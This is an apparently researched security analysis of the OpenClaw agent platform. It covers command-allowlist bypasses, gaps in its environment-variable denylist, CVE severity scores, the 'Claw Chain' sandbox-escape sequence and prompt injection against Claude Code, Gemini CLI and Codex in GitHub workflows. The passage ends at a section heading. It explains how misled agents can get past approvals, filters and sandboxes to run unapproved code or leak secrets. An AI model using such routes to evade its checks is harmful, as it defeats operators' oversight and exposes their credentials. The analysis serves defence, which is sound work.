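Suppose an agent asks to search an operator's project for lines marked "TODO", and the operator chooses "always". OpenClaw's guide shows a sample entry from just such a search. It records the search program's location and the text of the original command, but has no pattern for the arguments. An entry without one matches every use of the program, so the following week the agent can search her tax folder without asking, and the results go to the model. The checker is applying the entry correctly, but the operator thought she was approving only the "TODO" search.

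The path in the sample entry also contains a wildcard that matches every project folder, so if the agent downloads a project that has a program of the same name in the expected subfolder, the entry matches that program too.

An operator can narrow an entry by adding an argument pattern, for example to let the Python interpreter run one named script. This works only if the operator also deletes any older Python entry that has no pattern, because OpenClaw falls back to the broader entry when the narrower one does not match. The pattern checks the script's name and not its contents, so anyone who can edit the script can change what the entry permits. When a separate setting is on, nodes treat a program as allowlisted if an installed skill refers to it. This lets the choice of a skill widen the command policy, and the guide recommends leaving the setting off where the operator wants strict control.

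OpenClaw has also stored programs as trusted when they had not run. A shell ignores text after a comment mark, but the code that created lasting approvals did not. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, a caller who received an "always" approval could get a command in the comment stored as trusted and run it later.

### Whether the bypasses share one cause

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the three bypasses patched between 22 and 24 February all happened because OpenClaw checked commands by matching strings, although a command's safety depends on what it means when it runs. They apply the same explanation to OpenClaw's command checks more generally, which accounted for 77 of the advisories they counted.

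This describes the flaws accurately, since in each case the checker interpreted the command differently from how it ran, but it is less useful for choosing a repair. Only the line-break flaw was a mistake about how a shell divides text. With BusyBox, OpenClaw found the right file but did not recognise that it contained a shell, so it stored too broad an approval. With `sort`, OpenClaw missed a rule specific to that program, which even a perfect shell parser would have missed. The paper's clearest evidence for its claim is that the developers had to write a new module to handle BusyBox and Toybox, but that module added missing information about the two programs and left the string matching in place.

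The claim is also too broad. The paper includes environment variables in the same family, although a variable can change what an approved command does without changing the command's text. The trusted-directory flaw, which is not one of the three the paper discusses, fits even less well, because OpenClaw interpreted the command correctly but ran the wrong file.

A more likely shared fault is that OpenClaw accepted things it did not recognise. It let unknown options through and treated unknown wrappers as ordinary programs. The line-break flaw is an exception, because there the checker misinterpreted the command rather than failing to recognise part of it. The user tdjackey reported four of the five flaws, all except the BusyBox one, which suggests that someone who understood one mismatch could find others fairly easily.

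### Longer lists, better parsers and direct arguments

Extending a denylist is the least disruptive repair, because maintainers add each new wrapper or option and all other commands keep working. But it blocks only the wrappers and options that somebody has already found. The terminal recorder bypass was found about five weeks after the maintainers fixed the handling of BusyBox and Toybox.

Although a better parser keeps more of the shell available, OpenClaw's has become safer partly by refusing more. According to OpenClaw's advanced guide to approvals, allowlist mode prevents commands from redirecting output to a file and rejects nested commands even when they are harmless. The Mac app treats almost any shell punctuation as an allowlist mismatch unless the operator has allowlisted the shell itself. The parser has still needed repeated fixes. Corgea's *OpenClaw's exec allowlist analysis rejects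 shell expansion in unquoted heredocs* reports that version 2026.4.22 closed a gap involving blocks of text embedded in a command, and OffSeq reports that version 2026.5.12 fixed one in which combined shell options confused a repeated check.

OSV's *OpenClaw has exec allowlist/safeBins policy-runtime mismatch via env -S wrapper interpretation* (2026) describes a wrapper that split its own arguments in a way the checker was not built to handle. The February fix changed OpenClaw's method as well as its rules. OpenClaw now works out the arguments once, checks the result and runs a command rebuilt from it. The shell receives this rebuilt command instead of the attacker's wording, so what runs is much less likely to differ from what was checked.

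Suwansathit and colleagues suggest going further and running allowlisted commands without a shell, though OpenClaw's command tool still takes a shell line. Under their proposal, the platform would give the operating system a program file and a list of arguments, and the system would pass the arguments on unchanged. This would have prevented both the line-break flaw and the wildcard flaw. It would also remove everything a shell adds, including wildcards, variables, redirection and feeding one program's output into another. A platform could rebuild some of these features itself, or the model could work in several smaller steps. An agent that runs a dozen simple programs would lose little, but one that writes software all day would need the shell constantly, and an operator who sees constant prompts is likely to start choosing "always".

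Direct arguments would not have stopped the BusyBox, `sort` or wrapper flaws, because in those cases an accepted program started another one. None of the three repairs would help much with a program designed to run other code, such as an interpreter or a build tool. GitLab's *OpenClaw's tools.exec.safeBins generic fallback allowed interpreter-style inline payload execution in allowlist mode* (2026) describes a flaw that arose when operators added interpreters to the safe bins. OpenClaw had no specific rules for interpreters and applied permissive general ones, so a command could include code for the interpreter to run. OpenClaw's advanced guide now warns against adding interpreters and recommends the setting that requires approval for code written directly into a command.

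That setting does not cover code in a script file. If a command that runs a script file needs approval and OpenClaw cannot identify the one file that the interpreter will run, OpenClaw refuses the command. This rules out some ordinary work, such as running the scripts defined in a software package. Even when OpenClaw identifies the file, the script may start other programs, which OpenClaw does not check against the allowlist. For work that OpenClaw cannot tie to a single file, the guide suggests isolation or explicitly deciding to trust everything the interpreter can do.

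## Environment variables that overrode OpenClaw's host settings

Changes to environment variables can make a command do something the operator never approved, even when OpenClaw interprets the command correctly. A program usually inherits these settings from the program that launched it and may act on them without notifying the user. A tool call can include its own variables. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the platform adds these to the host's variables, replacing any host value with the same name. A filter blocks names that the developers consider dangerous, but between March and June 2026 the maintainers repeatedly had to add names they had missed, including the proxy and certificate settings in CVE-2026-41330.

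### What the variables control

A proxy is a server that forwards other programs' network traffic. Companies use proxies to log traffic or block certain destinations. Many programs read the proxy's address from an environment variable, so anyone who can change that variable can send those programs' traffic through a different server.

Programs that connect over TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, check the server's certificate to confirm they have reached the right server. Some environment variables set which certificate issuers a program trusts, and others turn the check off. Git, which developers use to track and share changes to code, has its own variables for this. Docker's command-line program reads variables that determine which Docker service it controls and whether it verifies that service's identity.

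These settings are more dangerous together. The owner of a replacement proxy can normally see which secure sites a program contacts but not what it sends them. If the request also weakens the certificate check, the owner can impersonate the destination, read the traffic and alter the reply.

Other variables determine which code runs. A variable can replace the compiler that a build tool uses to turn source code into a program. Another can set the address from which a package manager downloads and installs software libraries. Many interpreters and editors have a variable that names code or a settings file to load at start-up, before they carry out the command. An operator who had allowed a project build would see the build command she expected, even if an attacker's program ran in place of the compiler.

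### A filter that removes known names

Write $H$ for the host's settings, $R$ for the settings in the request and $B$ for the blocked names. The program then starts with the environment

$$E = H \oplus (R \setminus B)$$

Here $R \setminus B$ is the request without the settings whose names are in $B$, and $\oplus$ means that each remaining setting overwrites the host's setting of the same name. Let $D$ be the set of dangerous names, which could make a permitted command do something the operator's rules were supposed to prevent. The filter is safe only if it blocks every dangerous name, so that $D \subseteq B$.

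This is hard to achieve because $D$ depends on every program a permitted command might start, including programs that other programs start. $D$ also grows whenever someone installs a new tool or when an update adds a variable to an existing one. A developer can show that a particular name is dangerous but can't easily rule out others.

The alternative is to accept only a set $P$ of permitted names, which gives $E = H \oplus (R \cap P)$, where $R \cap P$ keeps only the requested settings whose names are in $P$. This filter is safe if no name in $P$ is also in $D$, which a developer can verify by checking each name in $P$. Omissions are also less dangerous, because a name missing from $P$ makes an ordinary command fail and users report it, whereas a name missing from $B$ can let an attacker in.

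As a harmless example, suppose an operator's host sends web traffic through her office's logging proxy. She has allowlisted a download program, and the agent uses it to fetch a public table of exchange rates. The request also specifies messages in German and a test proxy that she runs on her own machine.

| Setting | Host | Request | Result up to version 2026.3.28 | Result since version 2026.3.31 |
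|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | office proxy | test proxy | test proxy | office proxy |
| Language | English | German | German | German |
| Program directories | standard | not mentioned | standard | standard |

The last column follows the formula, in which OpenClaw drops a blocked setting and runs the command. If OpenClaw instead rejects the whole request, the download never starts, so the test proxy still has no effect. A filter that permitted only the language setting would have kept the office proxy in place from the beginning, even if no one had thought about proxies.

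In the older version, the exchange rates arrive as usual, and the only sign of a problem is a missing line in the office log. If an attacker had owned the test proxy, the office would have lost its log of the traffic and its control over where the traffic went, unless a firewall outside the agent allowed traffic to leave only through the office proxy.

OSV's *GHSA-9gp8-hjxr-6f34* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' assessment of CVE-2026-41330. They confirmed that the filter in version 2026.3.28 missed the variables for proxies, TLS, Docker and Git's certificate checks, and they changed the code on 31 March. The developers had assumed that their list covered the host's protective settings. An attacker had to influence a request that ran a command and set variables, for example by misleading the model. The attacker could then bypass the operator's proxy or weaken the certificate checks for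 that command, but did not gain the right to run other commands.

### Repairs from March to June

In version 2026.3.7, the maintainers blocked the variables that could start a helper program, some by exact name and others by prefix. Blocking a prefix also covers variables that a tool's developers add later with that prefix.

The filter did not yet work consistently on every path to a command. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30516 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reproduces an advisory about the gateway, where some code did not apply the shared policy properly and could let a blocked or malformed variable name through. OSV's *GHSA-39pp-xp36-q6mg* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-35650. Since version 2026.3.22, the gateway and the node have shared one filter, which fails closed on such names.

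The same code change fixed CVE-2026-41387 by extending the list to package managers. According to the advisory text in Averlon's *GHSA-j7p2-qcwm-94v4*, an approved request could previously redirect package downloads to an attacker's server without the operator noticing, and then run the tampered software. An operator who approved installing a well-known library might have received different software under its name.

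Version 2026.3.28 blocked two more environment variables. One pointed Git to a folder of templates, and the other pointed the AWS command-line tool to a configuration file. According to Corgea, an attacker could use them to run untrusted code or make a command use credentials the attacker chose. A researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab had reported the flaw.

Version 2026.3.31 blocked the variables named in CVE-2026-41330, as well as variables that select a compiler (CVE-2026-41373). According to the security company Rapid7, an untrusted model with an approved request could exploit the compiler variables to run arbitrary code during a build. The release also fixed a failure to block variables that set the source of Python packages, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41391* (2026). The maintainers had missed these when they blocked other package-manager variables in 2026.3.22.

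A list of blocked variables is hard to complete because other variables can have the same effect, as the tools for the programming language Rust show. In version 2026.3.31, the maintainers blocked a variable that replaces Rust's compiler, but not the variables that tell Rust's build tool to run another program around the compiler, which give an attacker much the same power. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42427* lists that gap, along with others in build tools, as fixed in version 2026.4.8. A later fix covered variables for rustup, the program that installs Rust and selects which version to use. OSV's *CVE-2026-62203* (2026), published on 17 July, lists 2026.6.6 as the version with that fix.

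Interpreters and editors caused similar problems. Version 2026.4.10 blocked start-up variables for a text editor and for the language Lua, plus one that changes how a program looks up network names. The advisory that Corgea reproduces describes the fix as a longer denylist with tests for the new entries. Those tests prevent later code changes from removing the entries, but they can't find variables missing from the list. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-62199* (2026), the filter could still miss interpreter start-up variables until version 2026.6.6. The record's title, which calls this an authentication bypass, is misleading because the fault was an incomplete list and had nothing to do with logging in.

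Environment variables can also come from a settings file, which many software projects include. When an operator opens a stranger's project, the stranger has written that file. In CVE-2026-53846, such a file could determine which program OpenClaw ran as its package manager while installing its own components. An attacker who supplied the file did not need to mislead the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-53846* (2026) lists version 2026.4.29 as the first without the flaw.

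The maintainers' advisory on CVE-2026-53864, which Corgea also reproduces, covers both kinds of source. Two variables that control Node.js, a program for running JavaScript (unrelated to OpenClaw's nodes), could pass the filter from a project's settings file, a tool call or a skill's settings. An attacker could influence a Node.js program that OpenClaw started later, or change where it wrote certain test reports. The effect depended on the operator's configuration and whether untrusted input could reach the feature. Version 2026.5.26 fixes the flaw. The maintainers advised anyone who could not upgrade against taking variables from untrusted projects.

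In June, with version 2026.6.5, the maintainers also fixed a flaw that a complete list of blocked names would not have prevented. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, lists GHSA-8f46-3xx3-8c9m (severity 7.7) as a way for a caller to exceed its permissions when the gateway and the node had different environments. In the formula, the two machines start from different values of $H$, so the same filtered request produces a different $E$ on each. For example, an approval based on the gateway's program directories could apply to a different program of the same name on the node.

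### Whether OpenClaw could permit names instead

At least eight releases between 2026.3.7 and 2026.6.6 added names that were missing from the list of blocked variables. A short list of permitted names would have stopped these variables before anyone discovered them, provided the developers had not put them on it. They might well have permitted some. Programmers often have good reasons to choose a different compiler, so a developer drawing up the list could accept the variable that selects one as an ordinary build option.

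The main difficulty is that software projects invent their own variables for tests, debugging and optional features. OpenClaw's maintainers can't list these in advance, so a strict filter would break commands that have nothing to do with security. Operators would then have to add names themselves, and might permit some they didn't understand just to get a command working.

She could avoid many of these decisions by setting the variables in the host's own environment, which OpenClaw trusts. The model could then run commands that use the values but could not set them. OpenClaw's documentation already recommends this for program directories on a node, because requests cannot change those directories.

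When OpenClaw prepares a command shell on the gateway, it also collects variables from the operator's shell start-up files, but keeps only a small set that it treats as safe and excludes anything that looks like a secret. After their list of protected settings failed twice, the maintainers likewise switched to a short allowlist of settings a model may change. Requested variables are harder to restrict this way because they serve many more purposes, but the maintainers could start with a few common names and let operators add others for particular programs.

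A filter can also check a variable's value. Git can send long output to a pager, a program that displays text one screen at a time, and an environment variable sets which one. An agent has good reason to turn paging off, so OpenClaw accepts two harmless values for this variable and converts both to an empty one, which stops Git from starting a pager, but it still blocks other programs. Checking values works well when a variable has a few obviously safe ones, but a proxy address or package source could be almost anything, and nothing in an address shows whether its owner is honest.

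### Why CVE-2026-41330 scored 2.0

OSV's *CVE-2026-41330* (2026) lists VulnCheck's CVSS 4.0 score of 2.0 (low). The maintainers had rated the flaw medium, and GitHub's database gives it 4.8, also under CVSS 4.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-41330 Detail* (2026) repeats VulnCheck's score and had no NVD assessment when it was published in April.

A related record, OSV's *CVE-2026-41369* (2026), covers missing package, registry, Docker, compiler and TLS variables. The same release fixed this flaw, which VulnCheck scored 7.1 (high). The table shows VulnCheck's assessments of both flaws and three others described above.

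| Flaw | Attack from | Special conditions | Privileges needed | Harm to confidentiality, integrity, availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41330 (proxies and certificate checks) | local access | yes | low | low, low, none | 2.0 |
| CVE-2026-41391 (Python package sources) | local access | yes | low | low, high, none | 5.8 |
| CVE-2026-41369 (package, Docker, compiler and TLS settings) | network | no | low | high, none, none | 7.1 |
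| CVE-2026-41387 (package managers) | local access | no | none | high, high, high | 8.5 |
| CVE-2026-62199 (interpreter start-up) | network | no | low | high, high, high | 8.7 |

VulnCheck scored CVE-2026-41330 at 2.0 and CVE-2026-41391 at 5.8. Its ratings differ only on integrity, where it expected low harm from the first and high harm from the second. This makes sense if a false proxy only exposes or alters some traffic while a false package source delivers an attacker's code. But if the command installs software, a proxy that can get past the certificate check can alter the software on its way to the host. The result may be the same unless the package manager verifies the package in another way. A score of 2.0 therefore seems too low for a command that installs a library, though it suits one that downloads exchange rates.

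The 7.1 score for CVE-2026-41369 is hard to reconcile with the other flaw's 2.0, since both involved Docker and TLS variables in the same filter. VulnCheck treated one as a network attack and the other as a local attack that depended on special conditions. It also wrote that an attacker could use CVE-2026-41369 to compromise the integrity of execution on the host, but scored the flaw as causing no harm to integrity and serious harm to confidentiality, even though a replaced compiler would more obviously threaten integrity.

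GitHub scored CVE-2026-41330 at 4.8, assuming limited harm to integrity in OpenClaw and limited harm to confidentiality and integrity in other systems, while VulnCheck counted only harm to OpenClaw. GitHub also assumed that the attack needed no special conditions. GitHub's view of the harm fits the flaw better, because the filter is part of OpenClaw but the command's traffic and the servers it contacts are not.

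Scores for CVE-2026-41387 are high because a redirected package can run code, but they vary. OSV's *CVE-2026-41387* (2026) lists VulnCheck's score of 8.5, while Averlon lists 9.7 (critical). *GHSA-j7p2-qcwm-94v4*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, scores the flaw as a network attack that needs no privileges but needs someone else to act. That fits a web page that misleads a model into making an approved request. Someone who scored the flaw as an attack by a local caller would rate it differently.

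Version 2026.3.31 also fixed the flaws with scores of 5.8 and 7.1, which gave operators more reason to install it. If it had fixed only the flaw scored 2.0, they could reasonably have put off the upgrade.

### The command and the environment in an approval

To exploit the missing names through a tool call, an attacker needs a command that OpenClaw will run. Someone who already has that may gain little from also controlling the environment. In OSV's *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* (2026), the maintainers explain that they rated the helper-program flaw medium because the attacker already had to be able to run commands and set variables. Under OpenClaw's default settings, which let any command run, control over the environment adds very little. A shell command can set variables for itself, so filtering the separate list of requested variables does little to restrain it.

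The objection is much weaker when the operator has allowed only particular commands. Suppose she lets the agent use Git to fetch updates for a project. An attacker who set the right environment variable could make the same command start a helper program that she never allowed. The maintainers identify this as the flaw, since the check covered the program and its arguments, but the program could also receive an attacker's variables. If she had instead allowed an interpreter to run with any arguments, an attacker could already have run almost anything, and controlling the environment variables would have added little.

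OpenClaw had already begun to tie individual approvals to the environment. Corgea's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* covers CVE-2026-32058, a flaw in approvals for commands on a node. Someone who had the identifier of an earlier approval in the same context could reuse that approval with different environment variables. Since version 2026.2.26, OpenClaw has stored a hash of the environment with each such approval, a short value that in practice changes whenever the environment does. If the hash is missing or does not match, OpenClaw refuses the command.

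This repair depended on both parts of the platform reading variable names in the same way, but OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026) reports that they did not. Certain names that Windows accepts could be missing from the approval record but still reach the program, so an approved command could run with variables that the approval did not cover. Version 2026.4.2 made the two parts handle names consistently.

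Even a correct hash only confirms that the variables haven't changed since the operator approved the command. A misled model can include a dangerous variable in its first request, and the operator may approve it without knowing what the variable does. Allowlisted commands run without a prompt, so the operator can't review their variables first, and OpenClaw relies on the filter to stop the dangerous ones.

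## Four OpenClaw flaws combined in one attack (Claw Chain)

Operators who don't want to rely on allowlists and filters can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, as OpenClaw's guide recommends. *Claw Chain*, published by the data-security company Cyera on 15 May 2026, describes how an attacker already inside such a sandbox could steal data, gain the owner's rights and leave a backdoor on the host. The attack combines four flaws. Two are check-to-use races in file handling, one is a gap in the command check that could disclose secrets, and one is a flag that let a caller claim to be the owner. Vladimir Tokarev reported all four, and the maintainers fixed them in version 2026.4.22.

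The races affected only operators who had turned on the sandbox, which is off by default, and had chosen OpenShell to run it. OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for creating and managing sandboxes.

### A path that changed after the check

OpenClaw's *OpenShell* describes two ways to store the agent's workspace, which is the folder the agent works in. In mirror mode, the default, the host keeps the authoritative copy. OpenClaw uploads this copy to the sandbox before each command and downloads the result afterwards. When the model uses a file tool instead of a command, OpenClaw's filesystem bridge works on the host's copy. In remote mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace to the sandbox once and then works on the files there.

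The bridge has to keep every file operation inside the workspace. This is harder than it sounds because of symbolic links, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location. OpenClaw checked where a path led and then used the path again, which made the operating system look it up a second time. Suppose the agent is saving a weekly summary in a workspace folder called "reports":

| Moment | Event | Where "reports" leads |
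|---|---|---|
| Check | OpenClaw looks up the path and accepts it | a folder in the workspace |
| Change | The attacker replaces the folder with a link | a folder elsewhere on the host |
| Use | OpenClaw looks up the path again and writes the file | a folder elsewhere on the host |

CVE-2026-44112 could let an attacker change files outside the workspace, and CVE-2026-44113 could let an attacker read them. Stricter path rules would not have prevented either, because the path was acceptable when OpenClaw checked it. The attacker has to change where the path leads after that check and before OpenClaw reads or writes the file, but an agent that keeps saving files gives them many chances.

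Neither Cyera's announcement nor the maintainers' advisories explain how a program in the sandbox would put the link into the host's copy. OpenClaw's current documentation says synchronisation never copies links in either direction. If that was true in version 2026.4.21, the attacker would have needed some other way to change the host's files, such as a second process on the host. The current version also uses a lock to make commands and file tools that share a workspace take turns, so a sandboxed command can't run during a file operation. Text editors and other gateway processes ignore this lock.

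### Keeping hold of the checked file

The general fix for such a race is to open the file once, check the opened file, and read from it without looking up its name again. The handle to an open file, called a descriptor, stays attached to that file even if someone puts another file under the old name. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) reports that OpenClaw now reads files this way. It refuses links when opening a file, where the operating system allows that, and compares the open file's real location with the workspace before returning any contents. It also rejects unsafe hard links, which give one file a second name and can make a file from elsewhere appear to belong to the workspace. On systems that can't report an open file's location, OpenClaw checks each parent folder in turn, which is probably weaker because it relies on names again.

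Writing is harder to secure because a new file doesn't exist yet and so can't be opened and checked. A program can instead hold the parent folder open and create the file inside it. According to OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), OpenClaw now checks the target's real location, rejects unsafe links anywhere in the path, and writes through functions confined to the workspace.

These functions may still leave a small gap. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* describes the platform's library for sensitive file access, which starts from a trusted handle to the permitted folder. For renames, deletions and some writes, the library needs an optional helper program to keep hold of the parent folders. The helper is off by default. Without it, another process under the same user account has more time to swap a parent folder between the check and the change. OpenClaw's OpenShell page claims that a link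 swap "cannot redirect file access outside the mirrored tree". That looks too strong if the bridge depends on this library and a hostile process is running under the operator's account. Operators who face that risk can make the helper mandatory, and the library then fails closed if the helper can't start.

### OpenClaw's bridge and NVIDIA's sandbox

The races were in OpenClaw, not NVIDIA's sandbox. The advisories list OpenClaw's own package as the affected software, and its maintainers fixed the flaws by changing OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw's *Openshell plugin* describes the plugin that connects the two products as included in OpenClaw. The plugin calls NVIDIA's separate program to create and delete sandboxes. NVIDIA's sandbox could have confined every command correctly while the bridge, running outside it, opened the wrong file on the host, so an update from NVIDIA would not have fixed the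 problem. News reports could easily leave the impression that NVIDIA's sandbox was broken. For example, The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* refers to "OpenClaw's OpenShell managed sandbox backend", which doesn't make clear whose code was at fault.

OpenShell can also run OpenClaw itself inside a sandbox. NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) compares the basic sandbox with a hardened version called NemoClaw. In both, the bridge would run inside this outer sandbox, so a redirected write should not escape it, though it could still damage OpenClaw's own files. NemoClaw reduces that risk by making the agent's home folder read-only and preventing changes to OpenClaw's settings folder.

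Version 2026.3.31 fixed a similar but separate race, CVE-2026-41296, so it is easy to mistake for a partial fix. AntAISecurityLab had reported that race in the code that reads files in remote sandboxes. OSV's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* (2026) explains that the code checked a path and then read the file in a separate step. According to OpenClaw's release notes, the new code holds on to the parent path and opens the file in one operation.

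According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the OpenShell plugin uses the same remote bridge, so the March release probably protected reads in remote mode. It left the races in mirror mode. The advisory for the write race refers to a local folder whose contents OpenClaw then copies to the sandbox, which matches mirror mode. Version 2026.3.31 therefore still contained all four Claw Chain flaws, and operators using mirror mode remained exposed to the races until they installed 2026.4.22. That version gave the mirror-mode bridge the same repair the developers had made to the remote bridge about three weeks earlier.

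### Secrets in a command that looked harmless

CVE-2026-44115 was a flaw in the command allowlist. A shell command can include a heredoc, a block of text passed to a program as input. Unless the command marks the block as literal, the shell first replaces any variables in it with their values and runs any nested commands. OpenClaw's checker did not account for this, so the approved text could "look safer than what the shell would evaluate at runtime", according to the maintainers' advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026).

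Suppose an operator has allowlisted a program that prints whatever text it receives. A misled model could use it to print an environment variable that holds the password for an online service. The password would then enter the model's context, and the model could pass it on through any tool that sends messages.

Cyera describes the flaw only as a way to disclose secrets, while OSV's *CVE-2026-44115* (2026) describes it as a way to run unapproved commands. The broader description is probably right, because the shell both replaces variables and runs nested commands in such a block. OpenClaw now rejects anything in these blocks that the shell would expand, but still accepts blocks marked as literal.

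### An owner flag set by the caller

OpenClaw reserves some tools for the owner, including the one that changes its settings. Programs on the gateway's own machine can reach OpenClaw's tools through a local MCP connection, but they must present a bearer token, a secret that works for anyone who holds it. Before version 2026.4.22, OpenClaw used the token to decide whether to accept a request, but used a separate header in the request to decide whether the caller was the owner. A program with an ordinary token could therefore declare itself the owner (CVE-2026-44118).

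Callers control everything in their own requests, so that header could not prove that a caller was the owner. The developers could easily have assumed it was accurate because OpenClaw's own code normally wrote it. The token is better evidence because the server issued it and can determine what rights come with it. According to the advisory that Corgea reproduces, OpenClaw now issues separate tokens for owners and non-owners, determines the caller's status only from the token that authenticated the request, and ignores the old header.

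Callers could forge the header that OpenClaw used to determine ownership. The server-issued bearer tokens were sound, and the maintainers based the fix on them. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.22* incorrectly says that OpenClaw derived ownership from "spoofable server-issued bearer tokens".

After identifying the caller correctly, the platform must still apply the rules for that caller. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) describes a later flaw in the same local connection that let non-owners skip the policy for owner-only tools. OffSeq's *GHSA-rj6p-xmxr-qj4h* lists all versions before 2026.4.24 as affected, so operators who installed 2026.4.22 to stop Claw Chain still had this second way around the owner restriction.

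### What each flaw adds to the attack

Cyera describes the attack in four steps. The attacker runs code inside the OpenShell sandbox, steals files and secrets, becomes the owner, and then writes a backdoor or changes the configuration to keep access.

The attack depends on the first step, and none of the four flaws provides it. Prompt injection may be enough if the agent reads web pages or strangers' messages, because OpenClaw's approvals don't apply to commands in the sandbox. Cyera also lists a malicious plugin as a way in, which is odd because OpenClaw runs the code of native plugins on the gateway's host, outside the sandbox, where an attacker would have little need for an escape. A program supplied with a skill fits Cyera's description better, if the agent runs it in the sandbox.

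The later steps depend on each other much less than the word "chain" suggests:

| Flaw | What the attacker also needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Read race (CVE-2026-44113) | a way to swap a path during a read | files outside the workspace, possibly including credentials |
| Command check (CVE-2026-44115) | influence over a command that OpenClaw checks against an allowlist | secrets from environment variables, and probably the ability to run other commands |
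| Owner flag (CVE-2026-44118) | a valid token and access to the local connection | control of settings, scheduled tasks and where commands run |
| Write race (CVE-2026-44112) | a way to swap a path during a write | changed files on the host, including backdoors |

Cyera says that an attacker can use three of the flaws in parallel from one entry point. Exploiting the read race doesn't require the write race, and neither requires the owner flag. In the earlier approval chain, by contrast, the later steps all relied on a stolen gateway token. An operator who blocked one Claw Chain flaw would often have left another route to a similar result. For example, an attacker who had become the owner could make lasting changes through scheduled tasks without the write race, while an attacker with only the write race might change OpenClaw's configuration directly.

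The owner flag flaw is the most likely to depend on another flaw. A program in the sandbox doesn't automatically have a valid token, though the attacker might find one among the stolen files or variables. The program must also reach a connection that accepts only callers on the gateway's machine. It may have no direct route to that connection, because a sandbox normally has its own local network address and OpenShell can run on a different computer. Cyera specifies "a locally executing process" for this flaw but does not explain how the sandboxed code becomes one.

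The command-check flaw fits the sequence least well. OpenClaw's allowlist covers commands on the host, so an operator who sends every command to the sandbox never relies on that check. An attacker could use both this flaw and the races against one installation only if its operator runs some commands in the sandbox and others on the host under an allowlist. That setup is plausible on a gateway with several agents, but Cyera doesn't mention it in its four steps.

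Upgrading closes all these routes but doesn't undo an earlier attack. Operators still have to replace any stolen credentials, as Cyera recommends, and a backdoor outside OpenClaw's files would remain after the update.

### Cyera's scores and the advisories

Cyera's severity scores mostly match those in the public databases for the owner flag flaw but differ widely for the race conditions. The table compares Cyera's scores with those in GitHub's copies of the maintainers' advisories and in the CVE records, which VulnCheck is responsible for.

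| Flaw | Cyera | GitHub's copy of the advisory | CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write race | 9.6 | 5.3 (CVSS 3.1), 6.0 (CVSS 4.0) | 6.0, later 8.4 (CVSS 4.0) |
| Read race | 7.7 | 5.3 (CVSS 3.1), 6.8 (CVSS 4.0) | 8.3 (CVSS 4.0) |
| Command check | 8.8 | moderate, no score | 8.7 (CVSS 4.0) |
| Owner flag | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.5 (CVSS 4.0) |

Cyera's score of 9.6 for the write race matches the CVSS 3.1 score in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team. CERT.hr's score is based on an easy attack that harms systems beyond OpenClaw and seriously damages both the integrity and the availability of data. GitHub's score of 5.3 is based on a difficult attack that causes no harm beyond OpenClaw and doesn't affect availability.

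GitHub is probably right about the difficulty, since the attacker has to win a race. Its view of the harm is less convincing, because a write that escapes the sandbox affects the host, and an attacker who can overwrite the host's files can stop it from working. Combining GitHub's assumption about difficulty with CERT.hr's assumptions about harm gives 8.2 under the CVSS 3.1 formula. That would match the maintainers' rating of high in OpenClaw's *OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root* (2026), whereas GitHub's database rates the flaw moderate. VulnCheck also raised its score, from 6.0 on 6 May, as recorded in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), to the 8.4 listed in OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026).

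Cyera has a commercial reason to make the danger look large, since it sells software that finds and protects sensitive data and ends its announcement by recommending its own products against attacks like this one. The maintainers confirmed all four flaws, so this motive casts little doubt on the flaws themselves. Claims that rest on Cyera's word call for more caution, such as its claim that each step looks like normal agent behaviour to traditional security tools. A tool that watches the host's files could notice a new link in the workspace or an unexpected change to OpenClaw's configuration. Cyera's counts of OpenClaw servers reachable from the internet are also a poor measure of exposure to the races, because they don't show how many of those servers used OpenShell.

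## Coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

In 2026 researchers also found ways past the rules of Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In these coding agents, the model reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. On a developer's own computer, a person can approve risky commands, but many projects also run the agents in automated GitHub workflows that nobody is watching. Events in the project start these workflows, such as a stranger opening an issue (a bug report or request). The host is then a runner, the machine that executes the workflow, and it often holds tokens that allow changes to the project's code.

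Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own repositories, using the default configurations. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he demonstrated the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. A single malicious issue was enough to start them, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026). CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that the security company Aikido had already warned that tools from these vendors regularly put untrusted text into development workflows.

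### How acceptable steps add up to a leak

Suppose a project uses an agent to answer bug reports. A user writes that the program won't start and asks which version the project ships. The agent reads the report, runs a command that prints the file with the version number, and posts the output as a reply. The operator would approve of each step, because reading reports is the agent's job, printing a file changes nothing, and the user should see the answer.

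If the issue instead leads the model to print a file that contains a password, all three decisions can be the same. The platform approves the command because it is read-only. A read-only command can't damage anything, but it can disclose information, depending on which file it reads and who sees the output. The approval code has no information about the later step that publishes the output, and the publishing code has no information about where the text came from.

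Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism" in every case (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*). He places the flaws in the "harness", his term for the agent platform. A better model would follow fewer malicious instructions, but the platform would still approve and publish whatever a misled model requested.

### Three rounds of patches for Claude Code Action

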